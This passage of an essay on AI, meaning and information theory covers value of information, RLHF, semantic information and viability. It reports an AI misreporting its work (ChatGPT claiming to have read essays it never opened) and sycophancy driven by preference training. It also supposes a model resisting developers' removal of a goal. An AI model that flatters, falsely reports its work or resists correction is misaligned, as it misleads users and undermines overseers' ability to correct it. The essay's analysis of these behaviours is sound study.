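She is less convincing when she concludes that fears of machines pursuing their own ends are groundless. In her own example, a system asked to reduce workplace injuries drastically proposes permanently closing every factory. A system that can carry out such a plan is dangerous whether or not it understands what it is doing.

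*Conversing with a Conversational Agent* (2026) defends a related view, that talking with a chatbot is a real conversation rather than a simulated one. The argument does not assume that the system is conscious or that its outputs are meaningful in the way justified human assertions are. So it is at least consistent to think that a conversation is real even though the sentences on one side are meaningless.

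### What went wrong for Guinzburg

On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view, ChatGPT never asserted that it had read the essays, so it can't have lied about it. Guinzburg supplied a meaning by treating the text as if it came from a cooperative speaker, which in this case was a mistake. They can still criticise a reply as false on its most natural interpretation. But they think a user should treat it like an instrument reading and ask how reliable the instrument is for this kind of question, because there is no speaker whose word the user can take.

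On Stone and Stojnić's simpler account, the replies were meaningful but false, since ChatGPT had not read every word. Calling the essay "stunning" was wrong for a different reason: people who say this imply that they know the essay and are expressing their own taste. Users can judge the sentences by the ordinary standards of English without first deciding whether anyone meant them.

Cappelen and Dever also face the question of whether ChatGPT was lying or was badly wrong about what it had just done, since an agent with beliefs either knew that it hadn't read the essays or didn't. A user would want to know which, because a liar and a confused adviser are likely to fail on different occasions. The case is awkward for their method too, which starts from everyday observations, including that ChatGPT will read over a user's work and suggest improvements. Guinzburg seemed to be observing exactly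 that. Cappelen and Dever can reply that people also claim to have read things they haven't, and that a bluffer certainly has a mind. But an observer can then mistake a bluff for reading, so the observations need checking before anyone relies on them.

By Grice's standard, the chatbot gave Guinzburg no reason for the expectations she relied on, above all that it would be truthful. The exchange may well have counted as communication in Luhmann's sense, since she drew her own conclusions from the replies, eventually including that the praise was empty. Communication in this sense can still mislead people.

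None of these views makes the praise evidence about the essays. ChatGPT hadn't opened them, so its praise could depend only on the links and on what Guinzburg had written in the chat. Similarly, the output of the island weather station's model gave no information about the day's weather before anyone connected the model to a wind gauge. If another system had opened the essays and output the same sentence, the sentence would have meant the same thing, but it could have been evidence about them. Guinzburg's question about Madonna was a good test because a system could answer it only if it had the text.

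Stone and Stojnić argue that even true praise can be manipulative. They imagine a later chatbot that really does read like an editor and finds the essays stunning. Gushing over them would still be manipulative if it led her to overrate the tool and keep using it. Training on people's preferences is known to produce this kind of flattery. ChatGPT's unrequested offer to write the letter to the agent could also have kept her in the conversation.

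## How usefulness enters the mathematics

ChatGPT's praise for Guinzburg's essays was worthless as evidence because it didn't depend on the essays. True, detailed information can also be useless if it wouldn't change what anyone does. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, therefore measures the value of information separately from the number of bits it contains.

### What a bit is worth

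A traveller reaches a bridge that is equally likely to be sound or out. Crossing gains 10 if the bridge is sound and loses 100 if it is out, and staying gives 0. Without more information, crossing has an average payoff of ½ × 10 − ½ × 100 = −45, so the traveller should stay. If the traveller could learn the state of the bridge first, they would cross only when it was sound, for an average of ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. Learning the state therefore provides one bit that is worth 5. The result of a coin toss is also one bit, but it is worth 0 to the traveller.

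In general, the value of a source of information with possible signals *yᵢ* is

V = Σᵢ p(yᵢ) maxₐ Σₛ p(s | yᵢ) u(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ p(s) u(a, s)

Here *s* is a state of the world, *a* is an available act, and *u(a, s)* is how good the result of *a* is in *s*. The first term is the average payoff for someone who sees the signal and then picks the best act. The second is the average payoff of the best act chosen without the signal. The difference is zero if the same act is best whatever the signal. It is never negative for someone who knows how reliable the signal is, because they can ignore it.

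The coin toss has no mutual information with the bridge, but value depends on more than the number of bits *about the bridge*, as two more sources show. A passer-by is right about the bridge 90% of the time, whether it is sound or out. An inspector never certifies a bridge that is out, but certifies only half of the sound ones.

| What the traveller learns | Mutual information with the bridge | Value |
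|---|---|---|
| Result of a coin toss | 0 bits | 0 |
| The passer-by's opinion | 0.53 bits | 0 |
| Whether there is a certificate | 0.31 bits | 2.5 |
| The state of the bridge | 1 bit | 5 |

If the passer-by says the bridge is sound, crossing has an average payoff of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so the traveller should stay anyway. A quarter of all bridges have a certificate, and the traveller can cross those safely for a gain of 10. The certificate is therefore worth more than the opinion, although it carries fewer bits.

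Now suppose the bridge crosses a shallow stream, where a fall means a loss of only 10. The passer-by's opinion is then worth 4 and the certificate still 2.5. The probabilities have not changed, so no measure that uses only probabilities could rank the two sources correctly for both travellers. The statistician David Blackwell proved in 1951 that one source is at least as good as another for every decision only if adding noise to the first could produce the second. Neither the opinion nor the certificate is a noisy version of the other, so which is better depends on what the traveller stands to gain or lose.

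Misplaced trust can make information worse than none. At the original bridge, a traveller who believed the passer-by completely would cross half the time and lose 0.5 on average.

### Choosing which errors count

Shannon's function for how undesirable each transmission error is belongs to rate-distortion theory. The rate is the number of bits per message, and the distortion is the average cost of the errors. The theory gives the lowest rate that keeps the distortion within a limit *D*:

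R(D) = min I(X; X̂), over all codes for which the average of d(X, X̂) is at most D

*X* is the original message, *X̂* is what the receiver ends up with, and *d* measures how bad it is to receive *X̂* when the sender meant *X*.

Suppose an office reports on thousands of such bridges over an expensive line. If it counts every error as 1 and tolerates errors on a tenth of the bridges, it needs 0.53 bits per bridge, and the best code makes mistakes in the same pattern as the passer-by. The office could instead weight errors by the loss to travellers who act on the messages, counting 10 for calling a sound bridge "out" and 100 for calling a broken one "sound". Under this second distortion function, the code that was best under the first has an average loss of 5.5. Sending nothing, so that everybody stays at home, is better, with an average loss of 5. Sending only the inspector's certificates reduces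 the loss to 2.5 and takes fewer bits than the first code.

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, show how to find the best trade-off by minimising

I(X; X̂) + β × average of d(X, X̂)

The number β sets how many bits it is worth spending to avoid errors. The solution has an exponential form:

p(x̂ | x) = p(x̂) e^(−β d(x, x̂)) / Z(x)

*Z(x)* only makes the probabilities add up to 1. The greater the distortion from representing *x* by *x̂*, the less often the best code uses *x̂* for *x*.

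Tishby and his co-authors regard having to specify *d* in advance as the theory's main problem, because the choice "is not part of the theory". Their example is speech. A transcript has far lower entropy than a recording, so much of the sound can be discarded without losing any words. But nobody knows exactly which components of the sound a listener's brain uses, so it is practically impossible to write down the correct distortion function.

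### Choosing what is relevant

The information bottleneck, Tishby and colleagues' own method, replaces the list of costs with a second variable. It looks for a short summary *T* of a signal *X* that preserves information about a relevant variable *Y*, by minimising

I(X; T) − β I(T; Y)

The summary of a recording keeps the words if *Y* is the transcript, and the features of the voice if *Y* is the speaker's identity. At β = 0 the best summary treats every signal alike, and as β grows the summary becomes more detailed. Nobody has to specify a distortion function, because one follows from the mathematics. It measures how much the probabilities of *Y* given the summary differ from those given the whole signal.

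Somebody still has to choose *Y*. Suppose a notebook lists whether each bridge is sound or out and whether it is red or green, with all four combinations equally likely. Let β be 2 and let *Y* be the bridge's condition. Keeping only the condition scores 1 − 2 × 1 = −1, which is the best possible score. Keeping only the colour scores 1, and keeping both or neither scores 0. If *Y* is the colour instead, the scores for condition and colour swap. The method therefore works equally well for a traveller who needs to know the condition and a painter who needs to know the colour.

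Tishby and colleagues present the information bottleneck as a natural way to quantify relevant information, contrary to the common view that information theory has almost nothing to do with meaning. That seems right once someone has chosen the relevant variable, but the method doesn't specify which mistakes about that variable matter. The passer-by's opinion preserves more information about the bridge than the certificate does, so the bottleneck rates it as more relevant, even though it is useless to the traveller. *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020) notes that mutual information seems to have been chosen by intuition rather than derived as the solution to a well-defined problem, though later work connected it with one.

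### Training on preferences

The first stage of a language model's training is equally indifferent to what errors cost. If a model gives a probability of ⅛ to the right adjective in a film review and to the right number in a drug dose, each adds three bits to the loss. Developers want some errors to count for more, but nobody could write a distortion function for everything people might ask. They can, however, ask people which of two answers is better. This is the idea of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the training on ranked answers that Coelho Mollo and Millière relied on in their account of grounding. The second network, called the reward model, predicts raters' choices by giving every answer a score *r*. In the usual version, it assumes that

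P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

If the scores are equal, the formula predicts an even split. If three raters in four prefer *a*, the gap between the scores is about 1.1. Adding 100 to every score does not change the predictions, because they depend only on the differences between scores. The scores therefore have no zero point, so they can be used to rank two answers but not to tell whether either is good enough to send.

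The language model then has to score well without moving too far from where it started, so the training program maximises

average of r(x, y) − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the model before this stage, *x* is a prompt and *y* an answer. The KL term is the extra code length from using π₀'s probabilities to encode π's answers. In the weather station example, a quarter of a bit a day was a quantity of this kind. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the ideal solution:

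π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) e^(β r(x, y)) / Z(x)

This has the same exponential form as the solution in rate-distortion theory, with a reward in place of a penalty for distortion. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the original model agrees with it 40% of the time and corrects it 60%. If the reward for agreeing is one point higher than the reward for correcting, training with β = 1 raises the rate of agreement to 64%, and β = 2 raises it to 83%.

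Preference training counts against applying premise 1 to chatbots. If someone swapped "calm" and "storm" in a model's vocabulary, its first-stage loss on suitably altered text would be the same, but raters who read English would give its weather reports lower ratings. The reward depends on both what the raters understand the words to mean and what they think makes a good answer. Chatbots may lack something, but not because their training is unaffected by what messages mean or are worth to people.

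### What raters reward

Comparisons capture many qualities that are hard to write down, such as whether an explanation is clear or a refusal is tactless. But they record how consistently people prefer one answer, not how much the difference matters. If three in four raters prefer the funnier of two jokes, and three in four prefer the correct of two drug doses, the gap in reward is 1.1 in both cases. Like the bit, the reward model's score doesn't reflect what is at stake unless developers give some comparisons more weight than others.

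Raters may also prefer an answer for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. They may find agreement more supportive or share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues use the term "sycophancy" for the resulting flattery and agreement with false beliefs. To measure how often reward models score sycophantic answers higher, they added a user's wrong belief to factual questions, for example with "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the answers that agreed scored higher on average.

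They then generated several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on prompts where agreement had earned a higher reward, and made corrections more common on the rest. Truthful answers usually earned the higher reward, but stronger optimisation magnified whichever tendency the reward had. Companies' own reward models may be better than the public ones in this test.

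Shapira and colleagues also prove that raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons and still produce a reward that favours correction on average, if they reject agreement almost unanimously in a few. Counting votes is therefore not enough to predict which way training will push a model. As a remedy, the researchers propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. This requires a program that can reliably detect endorsement, and it adds endorsing false beliefs to the list of errors that count.

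In late April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT noticeably more flattering, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the training for such updates uses several reward signals, and their relative weights shape how the model behaves. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. Before the release, some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response and later called that decision wrong.

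The users' verdict was misleading because people rate an answer when they read it, before they know how acting on it will turn out. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that, across 11 models, chatbots endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did. When members of a web forum had agreed that the writer of a post was in the wrong, the models still took the writer's side in 51% of cases.

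The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people, who either imagined being in a conflict or discussed a real one of their own. Each person got replies that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. Those who got endorsement rated the replies 9–15% higher in quality. They also became more convinced they were right and 10–28% less willing to make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, half of those who had received endorsement apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the rest.

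Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval, so some of the difference may be a reaction to being told off. The models they tested, including GPT-4o, are no longer current, but the incentive to flatter comes from what people like to read, so newer models would not remove it. Participants often called the flattering model "objective" or "honest", like the traveller who trusts the passer-by too much. Whether approval can track what is right when raters are careful is also a question about ethics.

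### Whether models compress and people preserve meaning

Some researchers have used the same mathematics to argue that models favor the wrong thing, short codes. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer et al., 2025) compared over 40 language models with human judgments from classic psychological studies of the 1970s. People in those studies judged 1,049 items in 34 categories, rating, for instance, how good an example of furniture a chair is.

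The researchers first used k-means to sort the models' vectors for the items into as many groups as people use. K-means looks for groups whose members lie close to their group's average. The researchers then scored the overlap with human categories on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The score averaged about 0.55 at each model's best layer. They also report an average of about 0.45 for the vectors that models store before any processing, which is hard to reconcile with their detailed results for individual models, which never exceed 0.29.

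Next they tested whether the models represented a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin. They ranked items by how close each item's vector was to its category's vector, then compared the ranking with people's typicality ratings. Most correlations were below 0.2. Closeness between vectors is therefore a poor guide to typicality, but the models might still hold the information in another form. Early probes of the Othello network, for example, failed to find the board because they tested for "black" and "white" instead of "mine" and "yours".

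For the final comparison, Shani and colleagues gave each way of sorting the items into groups a score, with lower scores being better:

L = I(X; C) + β × (average squared distance of each item from the centre of its group)

*X* is the item and *C* is its group. The first term measures how many bits of information the group label gives about the item's identity, and the second is meant to measure how much meaning the grouping loses. The models' groups scored lower than the human categories at every number of groups the researchers tried. The researchers concluded that models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" categories that preserve meaning.

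The conclusion doesn't follow, because the distances come from the model's own vectors, and k-means forms groups to make those distances small. For example, suppose a model gives each of four animals a single number that mostly reflects how it gets around, with the robin at 0, the bat at 1, the penguin at 9 and the seal at 10. People sort them into birds and mammals, while k-means puts the robin with the bat and the penguin with the seal. Both groupings have two groups of two, so the first term is one bit for each.

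| Grouping | Average squared distance | L, with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Robin and bat; penguin and seal | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Robin and penguin; bat and seal | 20.25 | 21.25 |

If the numbers reflected kinship instead, with robin at 0, penguin at 1, bat at 9 and seal at 10, the two groupings would swap scores, and people would look like the efficient compressors. The result shows that human categories fit the models' geometry less well than groups fitted to that geometry, which would be true of almost any categories from another source.

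A high score also doesn't show that people preserve more meaning, because the second term is supposed to measure *lost* meaning and human categories do badly on it. Shani and colleagues interpret the poor score as a sign of richness, citing earlier work on how human concepts support flexible generalisation and causal reasoning. That work may well be right, but the formula doesn't measure either ability.

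The study's comparisons between models also count against the idea that compression destroys nuance. Word2Vec, a 2013 program that learns one vector per word from the words around it, had typicality correlations of 0.35 to 0.44. Two text models trained to match captions with images reached 0.53 on one set of items. These models and BERT generally did better on typicality than much larger chatbot-style models such as Llama, and they also lost less at any given level of compression, by the study's measure. The comparison of losses is uncertain, because doubling every number in a model's vectors would quadruple the squared distances in the score without changing the model's groups.

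Across 13 of the models, the score was not significantly related to performance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Shani and colleagues could not test closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, whose vectors are not public. The largest model they tested had 72 billion parameters, so the study is weak evidence about the strongest current systems.

It remains true that models group everyday things roughly as people do, but that simple distances between their vectors match human judgments of typicality poorly. A fairer comparison would score the models' and people's groupings against something derived from neither, such as how well a category lets someone predict whether an animal lays eggs. Egg-laying would then be the relevant variable in the sense of the information bottleneck. Shani and colleagues explain that they had no such variable and used closeness within groups instead.

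### Tokens in place of bits

Bai's proposal for a semantic information theory is more ambitious. He argues that the bit has no semantic content, and that a theory of language models should start from the token as the smallest unit that carries meaning. He thinks this could extend information theory from Weaver's Level A, the accurate transmission of symbols, to Level B, meaning, and Level C, effect on conduct.

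Much of the theory uses directed information, a measure that the information theorist James Massey introduced for channels with feedback:

I(Xⁿ → Yⁿ) = Σᵢ I(X₁, …, Xᵢ; Yᵢ | Y₁, …, Yᵢ₋₁)

Mutual information is the same in both directions, whereas directed information adds up only what the inputs so far reveal, at each step, about the next output, given the earlier outputs. This suits a system that generates text one token at a time and uses its own output as input. Bai derives a directed version of the rate-distortion function for the first stage of training and a "rate-reward" function for later training. He also argues that next-token prediction can establish which earlier events help to predict later ones, but not what would happen if someone intervened. This claim doesn't depend on whether tokens carry meaning.

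Changing the unit from bits to tokens adds little meaning. Each of the 100,278 tokens in OLMo 2's vocabulary can be written as a string of 17 bits and recovered exactly. Tokenizers split text largely for efficiency, and Sahasrabudhe showed that permuting the whole vocabulary leaves a model's loss unchanged. Any meaning must come from how a model uses its tokens and how they connect to the world.

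Bai does represent tokens as vectors, and he measures semantic distortion with the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which compares two sets of points by the distances *within* each set. But two sets with the same internal pattern have a distance of zero, whatever their points stand for. Swapping "calm" and "storm" throughout would not change the measure, just as it would not change the entropy of the weather station's words. The measure may be a good way to compare the structure of two vocabularies, but not what they are about.

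At Level C, the rate-reward function needs a reward, just as ordinary rate-distortion theory needs a distortion function. The reward could come from raters, a company's policy or the system's own goals. The mathematics works with any of these but doesn't determine which to use. A saboteur who wanted travellers to fall could reverse the signs of all the payoffs at the bridge, and the same formula would give the value of information for the saboteur.

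## Whether meaning needs a system with something at stake

The traveller and the saboteur could use the same formula because somebody else supplied the payoffs. Some philosophers and biologists think that machines have no payoffs of their own. In their view, a thing can mean something to a system only if it matters to that system, and things matter only to a system that can itself fare well or badly. Falling through the bridge is bad for the traveller whether or not anyone writes down −100, but nothing bad happens to a program that gets the calculation wrong.

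"Means something to" can refer to understanding or to caring. A letter may mean nothing to someone because they can't read it, or because they don't care what it says. Anyone making the argument from stakes has to show that a system that can't care can't understand either.

### Caring and being alive

The American philosopher John Haugeland wrote in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". He was discussing programs that read stories, and he thought that only a reader who cares about things like guilt and self-respect could understand a story about them. His argument gives a reason to link caring with understanding, but it is more convincing for stories about disgrace than for texts such as tide tables.

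David Weinberger, a writer on technology at Harvard, made a related argument in a 2026 essay for the MIT Press Reader. He draws on Martin Heidegger's *Being and Time* (1927), which describes people as encountering things through their own purposes. An empty jar can be a drinking glass or a flowerpot, depending on what someone needs. Weinberger traces such needs to bodies that get hungry, hurt and tired, mainly to argue that chatbots are not conscious. The argument is weaker when applied to meaning, because a chatbot whose user is thirsty can also suggest drinking from the jar. The example shows that the jar's role depends on somebody's purposes, but not that those purposes have to be the chatbot's own.

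The enactive tradition in cognitive science bases its account of meaning on life. An organism has to keep rebuilding itself from the materials around it, and it dies if it stops. A sugar molecule is food for a bacterium only because the bacterium needs it. Tom Froese and Shigeru Taguchi applied this idea to AI in 2019. They argued that neither deep neural networks nor robots had solved the problem of meaning, because things are meaningful in themselves only to living beings whose existence is precarious.

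Froese and Taguchi also saw a difficulty for their own side. If physics determines everything a bacterium does, then its chemistry explains why it swims towards sugar, and the fact that sugar is good for it seems to add nothing to the explanation. They concluded that physics must leave the behaviour of living things partly undetermined. This is a large assumption, and it may be unnecessary, since both explanations can be true. Explaining why someone drinks in terms of neurons, for example, doesn't rule out saying that they drink because they are thirsty.

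Some enactivists accept that language models capture some meaning. Durt, Froese and Fuchs accept that statistical relations in text reflect part of it, because much of meaning lies in common patterns of use. But they hold that written words are only one part of using language.

### Scrambling what a system knows

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, turned the idea of stakes into a measure. They objected that when a scientist assigns a goal to a system, useful information has meaning for the scientist and not for the system. They also wanted a theory that, unlike teleosemantics, doesn't depend on history. Their method has five steps:

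1. Divide the world into a system *X* and an environment *Y*, choose a length of time τ, and specify how likely each combination of starting states is.
2. Choose a viability function *V*, which measures how far the system still exists at time τ.
3. Let the system and its environment run, and record *V*.
4. Start again with the same systems and the same environments, but pair them at random. This removes all mutual information between them at the start. The resulting drop in *V* is the value of the information.
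5. Scramble only part of the information, by making the system unable to tell some states of the environment apart. Of all the versions that leave *V* unchanged, find the one with the least mutual information. What remains in that version is the semantic information.

In symbols, if φ is a way of lumping states of the environment together:

semantic information = min I(X₀; φ(Y₀)), over every φ that leaves V unchanged

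They used negative entropy, −H(X_τ), for *V*. By one estimate they cite, only about one in 2^46,000,000 of the possible arrangements of a bacterium's atoms makes a living bacterium. A system with high entropy could be in any of a great many arrangements, so it is very unlikely to be in one of the few that are alive.

They give three informal examples. Swapping rocks between fields barely changes how many crumble within a year, so information about the field has almost no value to a rock. Moving a hurricane to another stretch of warm sea and cool air has little effect on its condition an hour later. But a bird that remembers where it hid its food for the year is more likely to die if someone moves it to a different forest. Both the hurricane and the bird need the right kind of environment, but the bird also needs its memory to match the particular forest it is in.

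They calculated the measure for a simulated agent in the middle of a row of five locations. Food is equally likely to be in any of them, and the agent knows where it is, so it has log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, of information. The agent moves towards the food and eats as soon as it is within one location of it. Food in any of the three middle locations is already within reach, so the agent loses nothing if it can't tell those three apart. It only has to distinguish "far left", "within reach" and "far right", which have probabilities of ⅕, ⅗ and ⅕. The entropy of that distribution is 1.37 bits, which is the semantic information, and the other 0.95 bits don't help the agent get food.

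Scrambling everything the agent knows lowers its viability by 22.1 bits. The model gives the dead state 100 bits of entropy, because there are many more ways to be dead than alive, and the 22.1-bit figure depends on that choice.

The method also specifies the content of a belief. When the agent believes the food is in the second location, that content is "the food is in one of the middle three". This is narrower than the list of changed probabilities that Isaac and Skyrms use, because it keeps only the distinctions that affect whether the agent survives.

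In a second version, the agent runs *away* from where it believes the food to be. It has the same 1.37 bits of semantic information, but the value of that information is −13.7 bits, since the agent would do better with random beliefs. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that negative value is what makes information mistaken. This seems wrong, because the agent knows exactly where the food is and errs in running away from it. A false belief can also help, as when someone stays off thin ice because they wrongly think the frozen lake is haunted.

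### Simulated foragers and bacteria

Other researchers have since applied the measure to more realistic simulations. In *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023) simulated a forager that burns fuel as it moves and dies when it runs out. It detects food up to four units away and collects any within one unit. The researchers gradually worsened its sense of direction, simulating 10,000 lives at each of 200 levels of noise.

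Errors of up to about 14.5 degrees did almost no harm, because a forager that aims that far wide of food four units away still passes within reach of it. With larger errors it sometimes missed, and its expected lifetime fell steeply. If *r* is its reach and *R* the range of its sensor, the threshold is

log₂ (π / arcsin(r/R)) = 3.6 bits for each piece of food it detects

The threshold depends only on this geometry, not on how fast the forager moves or burns fuel. It was the same for four ways of searching.

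Above the threshold, each extra digit of precision in the forager's aim still shortens the route slightly and saves a tiny amount of fuel. An exact angle has infinitely many digits, so if viability had to stay exactly the same, infinitely many bits would count as semantic. Getting a finite answer requires deciding how much loss of viability is negligible.

In *Semantic Information in MC* (2024), Brand, Wang and colleagues simulated a bacterium that counts the pieces of food around it, up to nine. It keeps going straight while the count holds steady or rises, and otherwise moves at random. When food was scarcest, a bacterium that could count only to three kept at least 90% of the best survival rate, the threshold they had set. With more food it had to count to four, because a bacterium whose count is always at its maximum can't notice when food is getting sparser.

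*Exo-Daisy World* (2024) applies the same measure to a model planet's biosphere. These studies show that researchers can calculate the measure for quite different systems. They provide less evidence that it measures meaning, because the researchers chose what counted as survival in each case.

### Deciding what counts as existing

Kolchinsky and Wolpert admit that the scientist chooses the viability function, which defines what counts as the system continuing to exist. Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues, including Kolchinsky, deny in *The Physics of Life* (2025) that it is imposed from outside and say that it emerges from the system's own dynamics. The earlier position seems more accurate. If someone scrambles a robot vacuum cleaner's memory of where its charger is, the robot soon stops with a flat battery, so the information was valuable if existing means being able to run. But a robot with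 a flat battery stays in one piece for years, so the same information had almost no value if existing means having low entropy.

Low entropy also doesn't guarantee that a system remains the same thing. Kolchinsky and Wolpert note that a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so a person who turned into a rhinoceros would lose little viability by this measure. One could instead list the states in which the system counts as viable, but they point out that nobody can do this precisely even for a bacterium. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) applies the theory to an engineered system, where such a list would describe what the engineers want.

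Kolchinsky and Wolpert reply that staying in existence differs from other goals because almost any other goal requires it. They also hope that scientists will eventually derive the viability function from a system's dynamics. The first point is largely true, but it makes survival a means to other goals without making those goals matter.

*Causal Leverage Density* (2024) proposes a measure that counts information as semantic if it has causal power over a system's future, whether the system is living, non-living or technological. Viability has no special role, so the measure avoids having to define existence. But a chatbot's prompt would then easily qualify, because it changes what the chatbot outputs, and information would no longer have to matter *to* the system.

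### Acting to stay within bounds

Active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, connects stakes with action. An organism has a generative model, which predicts what it will sense, and it acts so that its body stays within the bounds it needs, such as a safe temperature. *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* describes how an agent chooses between plans by minimising a quantity called expected free energy, which combines getting what it prefers with reducing its uncertainty. A common way to write it is

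G = −(average of log₂ p(o)) − I(s; o)

Here *o* is an outcome, and *p(o)* is high for outcomes the agent prefers. *I(s; o)* is the mutual information between the hidden state of the world, *s*, and the outcome. It measures how much the agent can expect to learn. The agent picks the plan with the lowest *G*.

Suppose a bird can visit a familiar bush, where it finds berries nine times in ten and has nothing left to learn, or a new bush that is equally likely to have berries or not. If it visits the new bush, it learns whether there are berries there, which is one bit of information. A very hungry bird assigns a *p* of 0.9 to being fed and 0.1 to going hungry, while a less hungry bird assigns 0.7 and 0.3.

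| | Familiar bush | New bush | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hungry bird | 0.47 | 0.74 | Familiar bush |
| Less hungry bird | 0.64 | 0.13 | New bush |

*Generating meaning* (Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues, 2024) compares such agents with generative AI. Both use generative models, but organisms learn theirs while controlling the actions that keep them alive, so the world constantly tests what they have learned. Pezzulo and colleagues argue that this is essential to genuine understanding and that language models, which learn passively, lack it. *Comparing how generative AI and living organisms generate meaning suggests future direction* (Bownds, 2024) reprints their main points, including the claim that purposive action gives organisms "a core understanding and a sense of mattering" on which later knowledge rests. Pezzulo and colleagues suggest that future AI systems might learn what things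 allow them to do before, or instead of, training on passive data.

The proposal combines two requirements. The first is that the system acts and finds out what happens, which machines can do. Some robots, for example, are trained on whether their movements succeed. "Passive" also describes the first stage of a language model's training better than later stages, in which a model may write a program and get a reward if the program works. The second requirement is that the results matter to the system. The formula doesn't supply this, because *p(o)* has to come from outside it. A bird's preference for being fed comes from its body and ancestry, but a programmer can type in 0.9 for any outcome, and the calculation will be the same.

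*The Problem of Meaning* argues that minimising expected free energy could serve as an artificial agent's own norm, so that its surroundings would mean something to it and not only to its users. *A tale of two densities* likewise argues that active inference is an enactive theory. Critics doubt this because enactivists require an agent to be the source of its interactions with the world, whereas a system might minimise free energy merely by being in balance with its surroundings. *The Problem of Meaning* also considers the objection that a simulated agent might only model autonomy without having it, just as a model of intelligence may lack intelligence, and that real autonomy might require a material body.

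### What survival leaves unexplained

People often value things that shorten their lives. A smoker's knowledge of where to buy cigarettes helps him get what he wants, but it has negative value on Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure, like the knowledge of the agent that ran away from food.

Biologists would expect some of this, because natural selection favours reproduction, not long life. Bartlett and colleagues describe a related measure, the fitness value of information, which concerns the growth of a whole population. Suppose wet and dry years are equally likely, and each seed can grow in only one kind of year. With no forecast, a plant does best to produce equal numbers of both kinds of seed, and half of them fail every year. With a perfect forecast, which provides one bit, no seed need fail, so the population multiplies by twice as much each year. An imperfect forecast raises the growth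 rate, measured in doublings per year, by the number of bits of mutual information between the forecast and the weather. Here, unlike in the bridge example, the value of the information matches its amount in bits. But the measure still doesn't fit the smoker, because people don't smoke to have more descendants.

Enactivists can reply that things other than life can be at stake. People also maintain habits, friendships and careers, which can break down, and a smoker may be maintaining a way of living. This extension is sensible, but it weakens the case against machines, because if a pattern of activity can be at stake when no life is, a system that isn't alive might have something at stake too.

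Survival is even less help in explaining what a term like "prime number" means. Scrambling what a mathematician knows about primes would hardly affect how long she lives, so the measure would count most of that knowledge as making no difference. She may earn her living from it, but 7 is prime because only 1 and 7 divide it. A defender can say, with Pezzulo and colleagues, that abstract knowledge rests on an earlier understanding that came from staying alive. Human minds may have developed that way, but it doesn't follow that every system has to acquire the concept that way.

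A cleaner test uses two identical copies of the harbour controller, which read the same wind gauge and close the same kind of gates. The harbour master will permanently cut the second copy's power if a boat is damaged. If viability means continuing to run, information about storms is semantic for the second copy and not for the first. Yet both would predict the same storms and answer every question about them the same way, so it is hard to believe that only one understands the word "storm". The difference in stakes may affect whether storms *matter* to a controller, which is the other sense in which storms can mean something to it.

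Even that is doubtful, because storms can matter to the controller only if losing power is bad for it. A hurricane can end too, but few people think that ending is bad for it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure can show whether information helps a system last, but not whether lasting is good for the system. Some enactivists would say that lasting is good for any system that is alive. Weinberger's examples of hunger and pain suggest instead that the system has to *feel* something, which a viability function doesn't measure.

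### Whether a trained goal can become a system's own

Bartlett and colleagues say that organisms differ from most non-living systems in having intrinsic goals, whereas a scientist or engineer assigns goals to a machine. But people don't choose most of their goals from nothing either. Evolution gave them hunger and a tendency to love their children, and upbringing gave them many of their other aims.

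Suppose parents make their daughter practise the violin. Thirty years later, after they have died, she turns down a better-paid job because it would leave her no time to play. The goal began as theirs but is plainly hers now, because she kept playing when nobody rewarded her and gave up other things for it. So the fact that developers gave a model its goals doesn't by itself show that those goals can't become the model's own.

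Some of the same evidence would be too easy for a model to provide. A trained model keeps its tendencies after the rewards stop simply because nobody is changing its parameters, just as a thermostat stays set to 19 degrees. Its saying that it cares is no better evidence than its reports of conscious experience. Other observations would count for more:

- The model pursues the goal in situations unlike its training, by means that nobody rewarded.
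- It gives up something else that training taught it to seek.
- If someone weakens the goal, the model works to restore it.
- Researchers find an internal state that tracks how the goal is going, and changing that state alters what the model does across many tasks.
- Failure has lasting effects on the model's ability to function.

Meeting the first four conditions would show that the model itself sustains the goal, which is a reasonable meaning of "its own". Meeting the fifth would make the model more like an organism, but it can't be enough alone, because the controller that loses its power meets it too. None of the five would show that anything feels good or bad to the model.

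If a model worked to restore a goal that its developers had tried to remove, there would be a stronger case that it has goals of its own than if it accepted the change. Developers might not welcome this result, because such a model would also be harder to correct if the goal were bad.

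## Knowing what people value and valuing it

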